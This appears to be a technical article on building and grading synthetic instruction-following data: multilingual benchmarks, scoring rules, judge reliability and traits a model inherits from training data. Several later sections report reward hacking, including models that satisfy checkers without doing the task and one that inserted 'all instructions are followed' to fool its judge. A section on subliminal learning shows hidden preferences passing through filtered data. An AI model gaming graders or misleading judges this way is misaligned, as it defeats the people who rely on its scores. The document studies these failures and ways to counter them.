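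The simplest way to deal with constraints that don't transfer is to drop them. Ojewale and colleagues removed every prompt with a rule about upper or lower case, from all six languages, which left 371 of the 541 prompts. *Got Compute, but No Data* (2025), which describes the training of a Finnish model, leaves out the 31 prompts that require an answer in a language other than English and keeps the other 510. *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (Moon, Hwang and Jung, 2026) keeps only format rules that transfer cleanly across its six languages.

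Dropping tasks that don't work in every language keeps the languages comparable, because every model gets the same tasks in each language. But the test then covers only what the languages have in common, so it doesn't measure whether a model can handle features that English lacks.

In *M-IFEval*, Dussolle, Cardeña Díaz and colleagues (2025) replaced constraints instead. They removed the word count and the rules about capitals for Japanese, and they added constraints that native speakers had devised for Japanese, French and Spanish. One bans katakana, the Japanese script used mostly for foreign words. Others require the informal "you" in French, or the letter "ñ" an exact number of times in Spanish.

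Including constraints specific to Japanese affects which model looks best. On the Japanese constraints shared with IFEval, OpenAI's o1 scored 84.8% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 81.2%. On the constraints specific to Japanese, o1 scored 61.4% and Sonnet 70.5%. Sonnet was slightly ahead overall, but a developer who tested only the shared constraints would have picked o1.

Native constraints aren't always realistic, though. Users are unlikely to ask for an email with exactly five "ñ"s, and Dussolle and colleagues acknowledge that some of their constraints may seem unnatural. A constraint on the form of "you" is much more realistic, since a tenant writing to a French landlord would need the formal one. The test is also small, with 115 prompts for Spanish and sometimes only four per constraint.

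Jayakumar and colleagues use both approaches and report them separately. For their native set, they searched texts in each language for passages that already met a constraint, such as using a common word twice. Gemini 2.5 then wrote a request that the passage might answer. As in constraint back-translation, at least one text should meet each constraint. The table shows how often models met every constraint, and its last two columns give averages over the 14 languages.

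| Model | IFEval in English | IFEval translated | Native set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.3 | 90.0 | 62.6 |
| GPT-5 | 95.0 | 88.9 | 75.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.2 | 76.1 | 63.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.6 | 38.2 | 64.1 |

On the translated prompts, the strongest models lose about 5 or 6 points compared with English, while Llama 3.1 8B loses more than 43. The native prompts are different in every language, so their scores can't be compared across languages. Strangely, Llama 3.1 8B scores slightly higher than Gemini 3 Pro on the native prompts, though it scores far lower on the translated ones.

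Perhaps Gemini writes longer answers and so repeats a keyword more often than the prompt allows. The checkers might also miscount words with different endings. Someone would have to read the answers to find out.

For most purposes, a developer should report one score for the constraints that all the languages share, which can be used to compare languages, and a separate score for native constraints. A single average of both would make languages with harder native constraints look worse.

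### The language of the instruction alone

Translating a test into French changes the language of both the instruction and the answer. Sun and colleagues vary only the language of the instruction. Their tasks ask for a translation between two fixed languages, with constraints such as keeping a data format or using terms from a glossary. They wrote the instructions for each task in seven languages (Chinese, English, French, German, Japanese, Korean and Spanish) and kept the text, the required translation and the checks the same.

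An answer that breaks a hard constraint scores 0. Otherwise, its score is the average of its scores on the soft constraints. The table shows the lowest and highest results for tasks with one constraint.

| Model | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.90 (French) | 0.93 (English and Spanish) |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.81 (Japanese and Korean) | 0.85 (Chinese) |
| Hy-MT2 1.8B | 0.72 (Japanese) | 0.84 (Chinese) |
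| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 0.36 (Korean) | 0.47 (English) |

The average gap between a model's best and worst language was 0.054 with one constraint and 0.050 with several, so a difference of about five points is normal even when the task is identical. Larger models tend to have smaller gaps.

This gives a rough yardstick for other tests. In the test by Ojewale and colleagues, Qwen3 8B scored 26 points lower in French than in English, far more than the language of the instruction is likely to explain. The rest of the drop must come from writing the answer in French or from faults in the test. The yardstick doesn't apply to Yoruba, because all seven languages in IFMTBench have plenty of training text.

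### Telling a weak model from a broken item

An answer may fail because of the model, the instruction or the checker. Zeng and colleagues had a language model sort failures by these causes, and people then examined the cases it flagged. The original English items need the same check. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) reports that many of the IFEval prompts flagged by an automatic check were indeed flawed or ambiguous.

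A developer can combine these ideas into a procedure:

1. **Test the checker without a model.** A native speaker writes one answer that meets the constraint and one that breaks it. The first must pass and the second must fail. For the Japanese word limit, a very long email would reveal the fault at once.
2. **Compare the prompt with the settings.** The keyword, number or closing phrase in the prompt must be the one that the checker uses. A program can do most of this.
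3. **Look for odd patterns across models.** Warning signs include an item that every strong model fails, or a weak model that beats much stronger ones.
4. **Read the answers.** The sample should include passes as well as failures, because failures alone won't reveal a lenient checker.
5. **Compare with the English version.** If the item and checker are sound, and the model passes in English but repeatedly fails in the other language, the fault is probably the model's.
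6. **Repair and rescore.** After a change to a checker, the developer can grade the stored answers again. A change to the instruction requires new answers.

Two model answers printed by Zeng and colleagues show why reading the answers matters. The prompt is a request in Malay for a five-day travel schedule with three bullet points, but the answers from Qwen2.5 72B and Gemini 1.5 Flash are both short poems about islands. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the models have learned too much Malay poetry. But two unrelated models are unlikely to make the same strange mistake, so it is at least as plausible that the prompts and answers were mixed up.

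The other prompt, in Chinese, asks for a joke that contains the Chinese words for "Thursday" and "merge" but uses only Swahili, which is impossible if taken literally. GPT-4o wrote a Chinese joke with both words and failed. Aya Expanse 32B's answer passed even though it contains the English word "tuck" and lacks "Alhamisi", the Swahili word for Thursday, so the pass shows only that the answer looked enough like Swahili.

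A test item can be valid even if every model fails it. All eight models that Dussolle and colleagues tested failed every prompt that set a number of "ñ"s. A Spanish speaker can easily write a sentence with five, for example by listing "niño, año, baño, sueño, mañana". If the checker accepts that sentence and rejects one with four, the item works and the failures come from the models.

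## Producing answers and grading them against the list

The constraint list also serves as a marking scheme for the several answers that a teacher model writes to each finished instruction. Every check, by a program or a judge model, gives 1 if the answer meets the constraint and 0 if it doesn't. With n constraints and the result jₖ for constraint k, the two usual scores are:

strict score = j₁ × j₂ × … × jₙ

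soft score = (j₁ + j₂ + … + jₙ) / n

Suppose an email to the landlord has 110 words, asks for a repair this week, is polite but firm and contains no legal threats, but gives the three dates in a sentence instead of bullets. It meets four of the tenant's five constraints:

strict score = 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 0 = 0

soft score = 4/5 = 0.8

The choice of score can greatly change how good a model looks. Ferraz and colleagues report that GPT-4 met 91.9% of the individual constraints in RealInstruct but missed at least one constraint in more than a fifth of the requests.

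### Selecting, pairing and rewarding answers

For imitation, a developer can keep the answers with a strict score of 1. Preference pairs need more care, because two answers can fail in different ways. An email without bullets and an email with 140 words both have a soft score of 0.8, and nothing on the list shows which is better. Wen and colleagues' IF-RewardBench, a test of judge models, accepts a pair only if the better answer meets every constraint that the worse one meets, plus at least one more. This rule also excludes some pairs with unequal scores, such as an email that misses only the bullets (0.8) and one that has the bullets but is too long and rude (0.6).

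Training on stored answers can leave many instructions unused. For IFDecorator, Guo and colleagues collected 64 answers to each instruction, but only 40% of the instructions yielded an answer suitable for imitation training, and only 20% yielded usable preference pairs. Neither imitation nor preference training improved Qwen2.5 7B's IFEval score of 72.6%, while reinforcement learning on the same instructions raised it to 83.7%. They had selected these instructions for their difficulty, so a developer with easier ones could probably use a larger share.

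In reinforcement learning, the developer has to choose between the strict and the soft score as the reward. He, Li and colleagues (2025) tried both with Meta's Llama 4 Maverick in *AdvancedIF*. Before this training, the model met every constraint in 51.4% of their test conversations. This rose to 53.6% with the soft score, 55.7% with an equal mixture of the two, and 58.1% with the strict score. The paper's table contains at least one error, since the three results for the mixture average 52.8%, not 55.7%, but the strict score has the highest average either way.

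In *Instructions are all you need*, Ren, He and colleagues (2025) found the opposite with a much weaker 7-billion-parameter model. It scored 45.8 on FollowBench with a strict reward from a judge model, and 51.1 with a reward that averaged the same judge's verdicts on single constraints.

The difference in model strength may explain the conflict. Reinforcement learning of this kind compares several answers to the same instruction, so the model learns nothing if they all get the same reward. If a weak model meets each of five constraints 60% of the time, independently, only 8% of its answers get a strict score of 1 (0.6⁵). In about two-thirds of groups of five answers, all five then score 0. For a model that meets each constraint 90% of the time, this happens in about 1% of groups.

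### What a faulty list rewards

Grading is also where errors from earlier steps start to affect the model. Suppose that splitting dropped the tenant's ban on legal threats, changed "under 120 words" to "about 120 words" and added a constraint the tenant never set, "mention the baby". Email A has 95 words, does everything the tenant asked and doesn't mention the baby. Email B has 125 words, mentions the baby and politely threatens to go to small claims court.

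| Constraint | Status | Email A | Email B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for a repair this week | On both lists | 1 | 1 |
| Be polite but firm | On both lists | 1 | 1 |
| List the three dates in bullets | On both lists | 1 | 1 |
| Stay under 120 words | Tenant's list only | 1 | 0 |
| Do not threaten legal action | Tenant's list only | 1 | 0 |
| Write about 120 words | Faulty list only | 0 | 1 |
| Mention the baby | Faulty list only | 0 | 1 |
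| **Soft score, tenant's list** | | **1.0** | **0.6** |
| **Soft score, faulty list** | | **0.6** | **1.0** |

Grading against the faulty list reverses the ranking, so a developer who uses the list will choose email B for the model to imitate, mark it as the better answer in a preference pair, or give it the full reward. Email B is not marked down for its threat because no item on the list covers threats. If the model is trained on the tenant's original message, it learns to break two of the tenant's conditions and to guess at one the tenant never set.

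Imperfect lists can still improve a model. He and colleagues trained a model on thousands of lists written by people, then used it to write the lists for their training data. On requests it hadn't seen, its lists matched human ones with an F1 of 0.790, up from 0.639 before training. If precision and recall were equal, about a fifth of its items had no counterpart on the human list, and it missed about a fifth of the human items. Some of these differences may be harmless, such as when one list splits a condition into two items and the other keeps it as one. Training on these lists still produced the gain from 51.4% to 58.1%, which the team measured with lists written by people.

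### How reliable judge models are

Even a perfect list is of limited use if answers are graded against it poorly. In 2024, Ferraz and colleagues tested judge models on answers that Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B wrote to 294 RealInstruct requests. Two groups of paid workers and the researchers decided whether the answers met each of 982 constraints, and the researchers reviewed the disputed cases again.

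The answers met 81.4% of the constraints. A judge that labels every constraint as met is therefore right 81.4% of the time without finding any violations. To avoid rewarding this, Ferraz and colleagues calculated F1 separately for met and broken constraints. Macro F1 is the average of the two scores.

| Judge | Macro F1 | F1 for broken constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Always "met" | 44.9 | 0.0 |
| Mistral 7B, with reasoning | 53.7 | 21.9 |
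| Mistral 7B, trained on GPT-4-Turbo's judgements | 63.3 | 39.5 |
| GPT-4 | 73.7 | 54.9 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, with reasoning | 79.0 | 65.5 |
| Paid workers, second group | 80.0 | 66.9 |
| Paid workers, first group | 85.1 | 75.9 |

GPT-4-Turbo came close to the weaker group of workers and cost $8.30 instead of $300. Asking it about all of a request's constraints at once halved the cost but lowered its macro F1 to 72.0, so asking about each constraint separately is worth the money. The human labels are also uncertain, since the two groups of workers had only moderate agreement (Cohen's kappa of 0.44).

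In the more recent IF-RewardBench, Wen and colleagues tested 22 judges on 842 instructions with about seven answers each. The judges had to check single constraints and also rank the answers. The ranking score is a Kendall correlation, which is 1 if the judge's order matches the human labels perfectly and 0 if the two are unrelated. The first row shows the scores of people who had not helped to build the test.

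| Judge | F1 for met constraints | F1 for broken constraints | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.923 | 0.744 | 0.755 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 | 0.609 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.887 | 0.610 | 0.525 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.882 | 0.496 | 0.395 |
| QwQ 32B | 0.865 | 0.455 | 0.356 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.840 | 0.251 | 0.181 |

The best judge recognises met constraints almost as well as people do, but all the judges are worse at finding violations. Newer models may have narrowed the gap. The weak judges still matter because researchers used two of them, QwQ 32B and Qwen2.5 72B, to grade training data in experiments described below.

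Judge models did best on constraints about numbers and formats, which a program can often check anyway, and worst on style and situation (such as playing a role), where the gap between them and people was also largest. The tenant's "polite but firm" falls into this group, and neither a program nor a judge model checks it well. Wen and colleagues suggest that a finer scale may suit such constraints better than a yes-or-no verdict.

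Taking the majority of five verdicts raised the open model GLM-4.6's ranking score from 0.422 to 0.484, and switching off its reasoning lowered the score to 0.284. Judges did worse on longer lists and on answers from stronger models. A judge that works well at the start of a project may therefore become less reliable as the trained model improves.

Developers can also train a judge. He et al. trained Llama 4 Maverick on human verdicts on single constraints, which raised its agreement with people from an F1 of 0.515 to 0.728, about level with OpenAI's o3-mini at 0.723.

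### Lists written by people

AdvancedIF avoids most splitting errors because no model splits the requests. He et al. paid experts to write 1,645 conversations, and whoever wrote a request also wrote its list of up to 20 criteria. This is a clear advantage over RealInstruct, whose reviewers had to work out what a stranger meant. Other people then reviewed the AdvancedIF lists. The experts kept only requests on which a model had failed, so the test is deliberately hard.

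The conversations average 6 to 10 criteria, depending on the category. With extended reasoning, GPT-5 met all of them in 77.9% of conversations, Gemini 3 Pro in 74.7% and Claude 4 Sonnet in 63.8%.

These scores still depend on a judge model, o3-mini, whose agreement with people is far from perfect. Under strict scoring, one wrong verdict out of eight fails a good answer, so a difference of two or three points between models means little. The experts also invented the requests for the test, so their lists record their own intentions, which may differ from what people with real problems ask for.

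### Answers that pass without doing the task

Suppose a developer grades the tenant's request only with programs, and a model sends back this:

> - 3 November
> - 6 November
> - 10 November

The answer passes both checkers because it has fewer than 120 words and lists the right dates in bullets, but it isn't an email. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means that a model gets a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. It is a more extreme form of the superficial compliance in UNSPECIFIC, where models met constraints by copying their wording.

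Strong models can also satisfy a constraint while neglecting the request itself. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) had three judge models rate from 1 to 10 how well answers to IFBench prompts addressed the actual request. On one prompt without a constraint, DeepSeek V4 Pro gave a full explanation and scored 9.33. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, it replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which received 2.00 for quality but full marks from the constraint checker. Across leading models, those with higher constraint scores tended to have lower quality scores.

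Training on checkers seems to make this worse. In all three pairs of Olmo 3 models that Yoon and colleagues compared, the version after reinforcement learning met more constraints but gave poorer answers than the version before it. Because Olmo's reinforcement learning also covered other tasks, they also trained five smaller models with rewards from checkers alone. The average share of IFBench prompts with every constraint met rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, while quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96.

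Some loss of quality is unavoidable, because an odd constraint can spoil a good answer, but a second training method in the same study avoided most of the loss. On prompts where a model failed the checkers before training and passed them afterwards, quality fell by 2.05 points when the rewards came from checkers alone and by 0.28 points with the second method.

Judge models don't prevent reward hacking, since a model can learn to exploit them too. In early experiments, He and colleagues found that their model added sentences such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers, which misled the judge. They added two criteria to every list, requiring that the answer contain no odd additions, such as long self-assessments, and that it not break off mid-sentence. They report that this solved the problem, but give examples rather than figures.

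A long list can also reward padding. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes medical consultation models that earned points for each list item their answers covered. Training raised their coverage by 5 points but lowered the appropriateness of their answers by 28, to less than half its original level. Two judges that saw the answers without the list preferred the untrained model, one in about two-thirds of comparisons and the other in nearly all. A judge from the same family as the one used in training found a smaller loss, so developers should test with an unrelated judge.

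The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that reward hacking often arises when a complex goal is reduced to a single number, and recommends more detailed criteria. The medical case suggests that detail alone isn't enough, because adding up the items produces a single number again, and a model can raise it by mentioning everything.

### Checking the intent and setting traps

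In IFDecorator, Guo and colleagues turn their separate check of the user's intent into a factor I, which is 1 or 0, and multiply it by all the other results:

reward = I × j₁ × j₂ × … × jₙ

For the three bare dates, I is 0 because the tenant wanted an email, so the whole reward is 0.

To measure hacking, they also wrote trap instructions that tempt a model to take a shortcut. A program then looks for four patterns in the answers:

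- a copied placeholder, like the bare "title" in brackets
- list entries without content
- repeated letters or words that only fill a quota
- copied section markers with no proper section

The hack rate is the share of traps in which at least one pattern appears. It never affects the reward, so training doesn't teach the model to avoid the traps.

The intent check lowered the hack rate from 14.5% to 7.6%. When rewards came from programs alone, the rate peaked at 65.7%. A model without the intent check scored 90.0% on IFEval, compared with 87.4% for the best model with it, so a developer who looked only at IFEval would have chosen the version with the higher hack rate. A 7-billion-parameter model performed the intent check almost as well as a 32-billion-parameter one.

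The traps catch only the shortcuts that Guo and colleagues anticipated. DeepSeek's five numbers might well match none of the four patterns. A low hack rate is therefore encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the answers are good, so someone still has to read a sample of them.

The second training method of Yoon and colleagues, called CALIF, works without a judge. It calculates how likely the model was, before this training, to give the same answer to the request without its constraints. Three bare dates would be a very unlikely reply to "write an email to my landlord". Two reference answers from the original model set the limits: one written with the constraints (usually the less likely) and one written without them. The reward depends on where the new answer falls:

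| Likelihood of the new answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| Below both references | The checkers' score |
| Between the references | The checkers' score, plus 0.1 if the answer meets any constraint |
| Above both references | 0 |

The upper limit is needed because repeated phrases are also highly predictable, so a model rewarded only for likelihood soon starts to repeat itself. With CALIF, the five models met every constraint in 34.6% of the IFBench prompts, and quality stayed at 4.59. The gain in constraints met was less than half the gain from training on checkers alone. But on three other benchmarks, CALIF beat the original models in 40 of 45 comparisons, while training on checkers alone beat them in 14.

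### Checklists from real requests

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) applies list-based grading to 130,000 requests from WildChat and compares two ways of generating the lists. In the direct method, Qwen2.5 72B writes a checklist from the request alone. In the candidate-based method, it also uses answers of varying quality from four smaller models, and lists all the ways an answer could fail. It gives each item an importance weight from 0 to 100.

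For the tenant's request, a weak model might write an email that never explains what is wrong with the boiler. The candidate-based method could then add "describes the fault", a requirement the tenant assumed but did not state. In a manual comparison on 50 requests, the researchers preferred the candidate-based lists 56% of the time and the direct lists 38%. Of the candidate-based items, 90% covered a single point, compared with 68% of the direct ones. The researchers also rated the candidate-based lists as more complete, but GPT-4o's ratings of 500 pairs of lists did not agree.

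To grade an answer, Qwen2.5 72B scores it from 0 to 100 on each item, 25 times over, and software averages the results. If a program can check the item, its result (0 or 100) counts for half. The weighted average over all items decides which of two answers is better:

score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here sₖ is the score for item k and wₖ is its weight. Averaging the program's score with the judge's protects against faulty programs. In one case, a program accepted a mixture of Spanish, code and Chinese characters as Spanish, but the judge gave the text 0. Averaging also weakens good programs. If a program correctly gives a 140-word email 0 for exceeding a 120-word limit but the judge gives it 80, the email still gets 40 for that item.

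The researchers kept the 40% of pairs with the largest difference on any item and trained Qwen2.5 7B on them. The table compares the result with those from other ways of choosing the better answer. A reward model is trained on human preferences to give each answer one overall score. The IFEval and FollowBench figures are strict scores.

| How the better answer was chosen | IFEval | InfoBench | FollowBench |
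|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 72.5 | 78.1 | 71.4 |
| Skywork reward model | 68.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B without a checklist | 68.9 | 76.1 | 70.3 |
| Direct checklist | 69.5 | 84.3 | 72.8 |
| Candidate-based checklist | 72.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 |

The same judge was much more useful with a list than without one. Guo and colleagues similarly found that replacing their judge's checklist with a single question lowered the IFEval score from 83.7% to 79.5%. The source of the list also matters. Direct lists reduced the IFEval score, while candidate-based lists left it unchanged.

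The paper's title is too sweeping. Checklists are better for following conditions, but not for everything people like in an answer. On the helpfulness benchmark AlpacaEval, the Skywork reward model raised the score from 33.5 to 44.8, while candidate-based checklists raised it only to 36.2.

Candidate-based lists also mix what users asked for with what they would probably want. When one user asked how dyspraxia affects incident command in the fire service, the list required a concise answer that covers several effects, though the user had set neither condition. Such items are useful in training because they penalise answers that neglect the task, but in a test of whether a model follows the user's instructions, they would add constraints the user never set.

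Early in the project, the trained model sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer. The researchers therefore added an item with the maximum weight to every list, requiring the answer to address the request directly, stay on topic and use a suitable tone. This item works much like IFDecorator's intent check, but a low score on it reduces the total instead of setting it to zero.

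### Rewards without an outside judge

The 25 scores per item took about four days on eight powerful graphics processors. Ren and colleagues replaced the large judge with a small classifier trained on the model's own answers. They added constraints to an instruction one at a time and had the model answer each version. For each new constraint, they labeled the answer written with it "met" and the answer to the previous version "not met". No person or stronger model checked these labels, though GPT-4o wrote the constraints.

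The labels would probably be right for the tenant's bulleted dates, since a model rarely puts dates in bullets unless asked. The ban on legal threats is a problem because most emails to a landlord contain no threats anyway. The email written without the ban would get the label "not met" even though it meets the constraint.

Such errors seem to be fairly rare in their data. Classifiers trained on the automatic labels were right in 85.3% of test cases, compared with 86.1% for classifiers trained on human labels. The table compares the classifier with QwQ 32B as a judge of soft constraints. Agreement is the correlation with human rankings for instructions with five constraints, multiplied by 100. The last two columns show the scores of a 7-billion-parameter model after training.

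| Source of the reward | Agreement | Seconds per group of answers | IFEval | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | | | 61.7 | 41.7 |
| QwQ 32B, each constraint separately | 74.8 | 37.1 | 72.5 | 51.1 |
| Small classifier | 61.2 | 0.3 | 71.7 | 49.1 |

The classifier agrees less with people but is more than 100 times faster, and the model trained with it is almost as good. This model does well partly because the classifier outputs a probability instead of a yes or no, so a nearly polite email gets more credit than a rude one. In an earlier paper, *Beyond the Trade-off* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2025), rounding the probabilities to 0 or 1 lowered the FollowBench score from 49.1 to 47.1. Programs are still important for checking the hard constraints, because the IFEval score fell from 71.7 to 67.5 when the classifier scored those too.

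The method doesn't separately check that an answer does the task, so its reward could be hacked in the same way as others. The results for the strongest 8-billion-parameter model include a small warning sign. Its IFEval score rose from 79.7 to 87.1, but its score on WritingBench, a test of writing quality, fell from 7.6 to 7.1.

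## What fine-tuned models take over from the data

Besides learning to meet constraints, a model trained on constraint data can pick up the data's narrow range of constraint types, the teacher's writing habits, and the assumptions of the people who wrote the original requests. If developers use the trained model to write the next dataset, its weaknesses can grow with each round.

### A narrow idea of constraints

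Constraints that a program can check are easy to produce and reward, so developers often train on them. According to Pyatkin and colleagues, Nvidia trained Nemotron-4 340B on synthetic instructions with constraints from IFEval's own list.

Most constraints that users write fall outside IFEval's 25 types. In RealInstruct, the test set by Ferraz and colleagues, about 66 of 1,055 constraints (6.3%) fit IFEval, and 11 of its types never occur. A model trained only on IFEval's types would get practice with the tenant's word limit and number of bullets, but not with the deadline, the tone or the ban on legal threats.

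Training on a few constraint types might still make a model follow instructions more carefully in general. Pyatkin and colleagues tested this by training Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, with reinforcement learning on IFEval's types and 29 new ones. They then tested it on the 58 types in IFBench, none of which were in the training data. The last column shows scores on AlpacaEval 2, the helpfulness benchmark.

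| Training | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Rewards from checkers | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Rewards from checkers and a reward model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The 19-point gain on IFBench shows that some of the skill carries over to new types of constraint, but the trained model still scored less than half as high on these as on familiar types. (The paper's introduction gives a final IFBench score of 45.9, but the results list that score for a Qwen model.)

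The training method also affects scores on familiar constraint types more than on unfamiliar ones. When Pyatkin and colleagues used the same instructions for both methods, reinforcement learning beat training on preference pairs by 10 points on IFEval (89.7 to 79.7) but by only 1.3 on IFBench (30.6 to 29.3), which tests unfamiliar types. A developer who compared the methods on IFEval alone would greatly overestimate the difference on unfamiliar types.

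A model can learn too narrow a range of numbers. In one experiment, the training instructions set maximum lengths between 20 and 40 sentences, while the test instructions set them between 1 and 20. Training on separate ranges like these consistently gave lower scores than training on the test's range, but training on a wider range that included the test values worked about as well or better. So a developer whose email requests all have limits near 120 words should add some with limits of 40 or 300.

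Two more experiments found that training carries over to other tests. *VerIF* (2025) used only five broad types of constraint and improved scores on most of IFEval's types, except those on the answer's language and on how it starts and ends. Ye and colleagues trained six models on 7,906 generated instructions and improved their scores on IFEval and on Multi-IF, a test with several turns of conversation. But their constraints are similar to IFEval's, with word counts, keywords and capital letters, so this is weak evidence that training helps with unfamiliar types.

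IFBench, like IFEval, covers only a narrow range of constraints. *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026) describes both benchmarks' checkers as applying to the full response, and according to the benchmark comparison in *LIFT*, neither has constraints on content. A high IFBench score therefore doesn't show that a model will follow a content constraint, such as asking the landlord for a repair this week.

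### Putting the constraint before the task

The fall in the AlpacaEval score from 33.5 to 21.3 suggests that the model also learned to neglect the task. Pyatkin and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate how well answers addressed each request with its constraints removed, and it gave higher ratings to answers from before the training. In an extreme case, a maths problem about a flower shop came with a list of required keywords, and the trained model only repeated the keywords in bold.

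To counter this, they combined the checkers with a reward model. An answer with a positive score from the checkers gained an extra point if the reward model also rated it highly and lost half a point if it didn't. This restored most of the AlpacaEval score but kept only about a quarter of the gain on IFBench.

Ye and colleagues report that their training did not reduce general ability, and scores on tests of knowledge, maths and code support this. But in two examples they print as improvements, the trained model followed the format instructions and gave a less accurate answer. In one, the model had to give the colour of an apple in at most five words, including "red". Before training, its answer was too long but correctly mentioned red, green and yellow apples. After training, it answered "The Red Color." In the other, a model had to explain how to pronounce "Gaza" and capitalise every word.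 The trained model used capitals throughout but changed the first sound from a G to a Z. Two examples don't show how common this is, but standard tests of knowledge and code could easily miss it.

### The teacher's habits

The teacher's answers have many features that no constraint list mentions, such as headings, bold text and a typical length. In *WILDCHAT-50M*, Feuer and Hegde (2025) collected answers from more than 50 models to the same WildChat conversations. They then trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B, each on 250,000 conversations from a single teacher. The table shows the copies' scores.

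| Teacher | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Science questions (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 37 | 41.0 | 29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 38 | 21.1 | 30 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 34 | 24.9 | 30 |
| Qwen2 7B | 29 | 17.3 | 30 |
| Command R+ 104B | 28 | 13.4 | 31 |
| Jamba 1.5 Mini | 26 | 25.1 | 28 |

Feuer and Hegde call the teacher's effect strong and unpredictable. It is strong for instruction following and chat, but the differences in science scores are all within the margin of error. The margin on IFEval is about 4 points, so the top three teachers are hard to rank, though all three are clearly better than Jamba.

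Neither a teacher's size nor its own scores reliably predict how well its student will perform. The largest teacher, Command R+, produced one of the weakest students. Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.3 70B have almost the same AlpacaEval score, but their students scored 41.0 and 24.9. Feuer and Hegde also compared these two teachers on six benchmarks and found that the better teacher had the better student on only half of them. With one pair of teachers and six benchmarks, that result could easily be due to chance.

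Formatting is much more predictable. The next table counts formatting in answers to 80 test questions.

| Model | Bold passages | Bulleted lists | Third-level headings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 741 | 230 | 135 |
| Its student | 808 | 260 | 149 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 406 | 116 | 22 |
| Its student | 331 | 109 | 32 |

Both students started from the same model, so the difference between them comes from the teachers' answers. If a teacher puts a heading above every paragraph, its student may add headings such as "Background" and "Requested Action" to the tenant's email. The email would still meet all five constraints, because the tenant didn't forbid headings. A developer can catch this by reading some answers or adding a check for formatting that nobody requested.

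Mixing answers from several teachers didn't help. The mixed data performed almost exactly like the average of its parts, so Feuer and Hegde recommend finding the best teacher instead.

### Preferences that pass through filtered text

Besides visible features such as headings, a model can take over preferences that can't be seen in the training text. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) called this subliminal learning. They told a teacher model that it loved owls, had it write number sequences, and removed any text that referred to the trait. They then trained a copy of the original model on these numbers, and it chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before.

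Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) tested this in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* with rewriting, which is closer to how constraint data is made. They told GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects. A judge model discarded paraphrases that changed the meaning, and a keyword filter removed references to the animal. They then trained another copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases. For comparison, they trained a third copy on paraphrases from a teacher with no special preference.

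The student's preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 points relative to this comparison, and its preference for eagles rose by 11.1. The effect was small for elephants (2.6 points) and wolves (2.1 points), and was not statistically significant for owls. Even paraphrases of insults to dolphins increased the preference for dolphins by 18.1 points.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) repeated the experiment with paraphrases of the Alpaca instruction data, and a preference for tigers passed from a teacher copy of Llama 3.1 8B to a student copy. A single direction in the model's internal activity accounted for the effect. The preference probably changes the teacher's word choices slightly throughout the text, and training the student to imitate those choices probably moves its weights in a similar direction, so that it acquires the preference too. The transfer works best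 if both models started with the same weights.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that it depends on LoRA, a training method that leaves a model's weights fixed and trains a small add-on. In their tests, the effect was strongest with medium-sized add-ons and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. In one set-up, Qwen2.5 7B mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% without one. The original rate was 8.9%.

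Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find the effect when they trained all of a model's weights, so LoRA is not strictly necessary. But their main model, Pythia, has only 160 million parameters and no instruction tuning, which may explain the different result.

They also tested whether preferences pass between different models. The table shows how many students preferred the animal more than every comparison student did, and the typical increase among those students.

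| Teacher and student | Share of students | Median increase in points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia models with different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo, in either direction | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer between different models is possible, but usually weak when the student is trained only on the teacher's text. It is more reliable when the student is trained on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word. With that method, a preference for bears transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models.

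Preference pairs can carry hidden traits between different models too. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) examines a method that selects existing pairs by this score:

score = [log p(y⁺ | x, s) − log p(y⁻ | x, s)] − [log p(y⁺ | x) − log p(y⁻ | x)]

Here x is the request, y⁺ and y⁻ are the better and worse answers, and s is a prompt that describes the trait. The score is high if the prompt makes a model lean more towards the better answer. Training on the pairs with the highest length-adjusted scores strengthened the trait in other models, even though no pair had to mention it. A biased judge model might select pairs in a similar way by accident.

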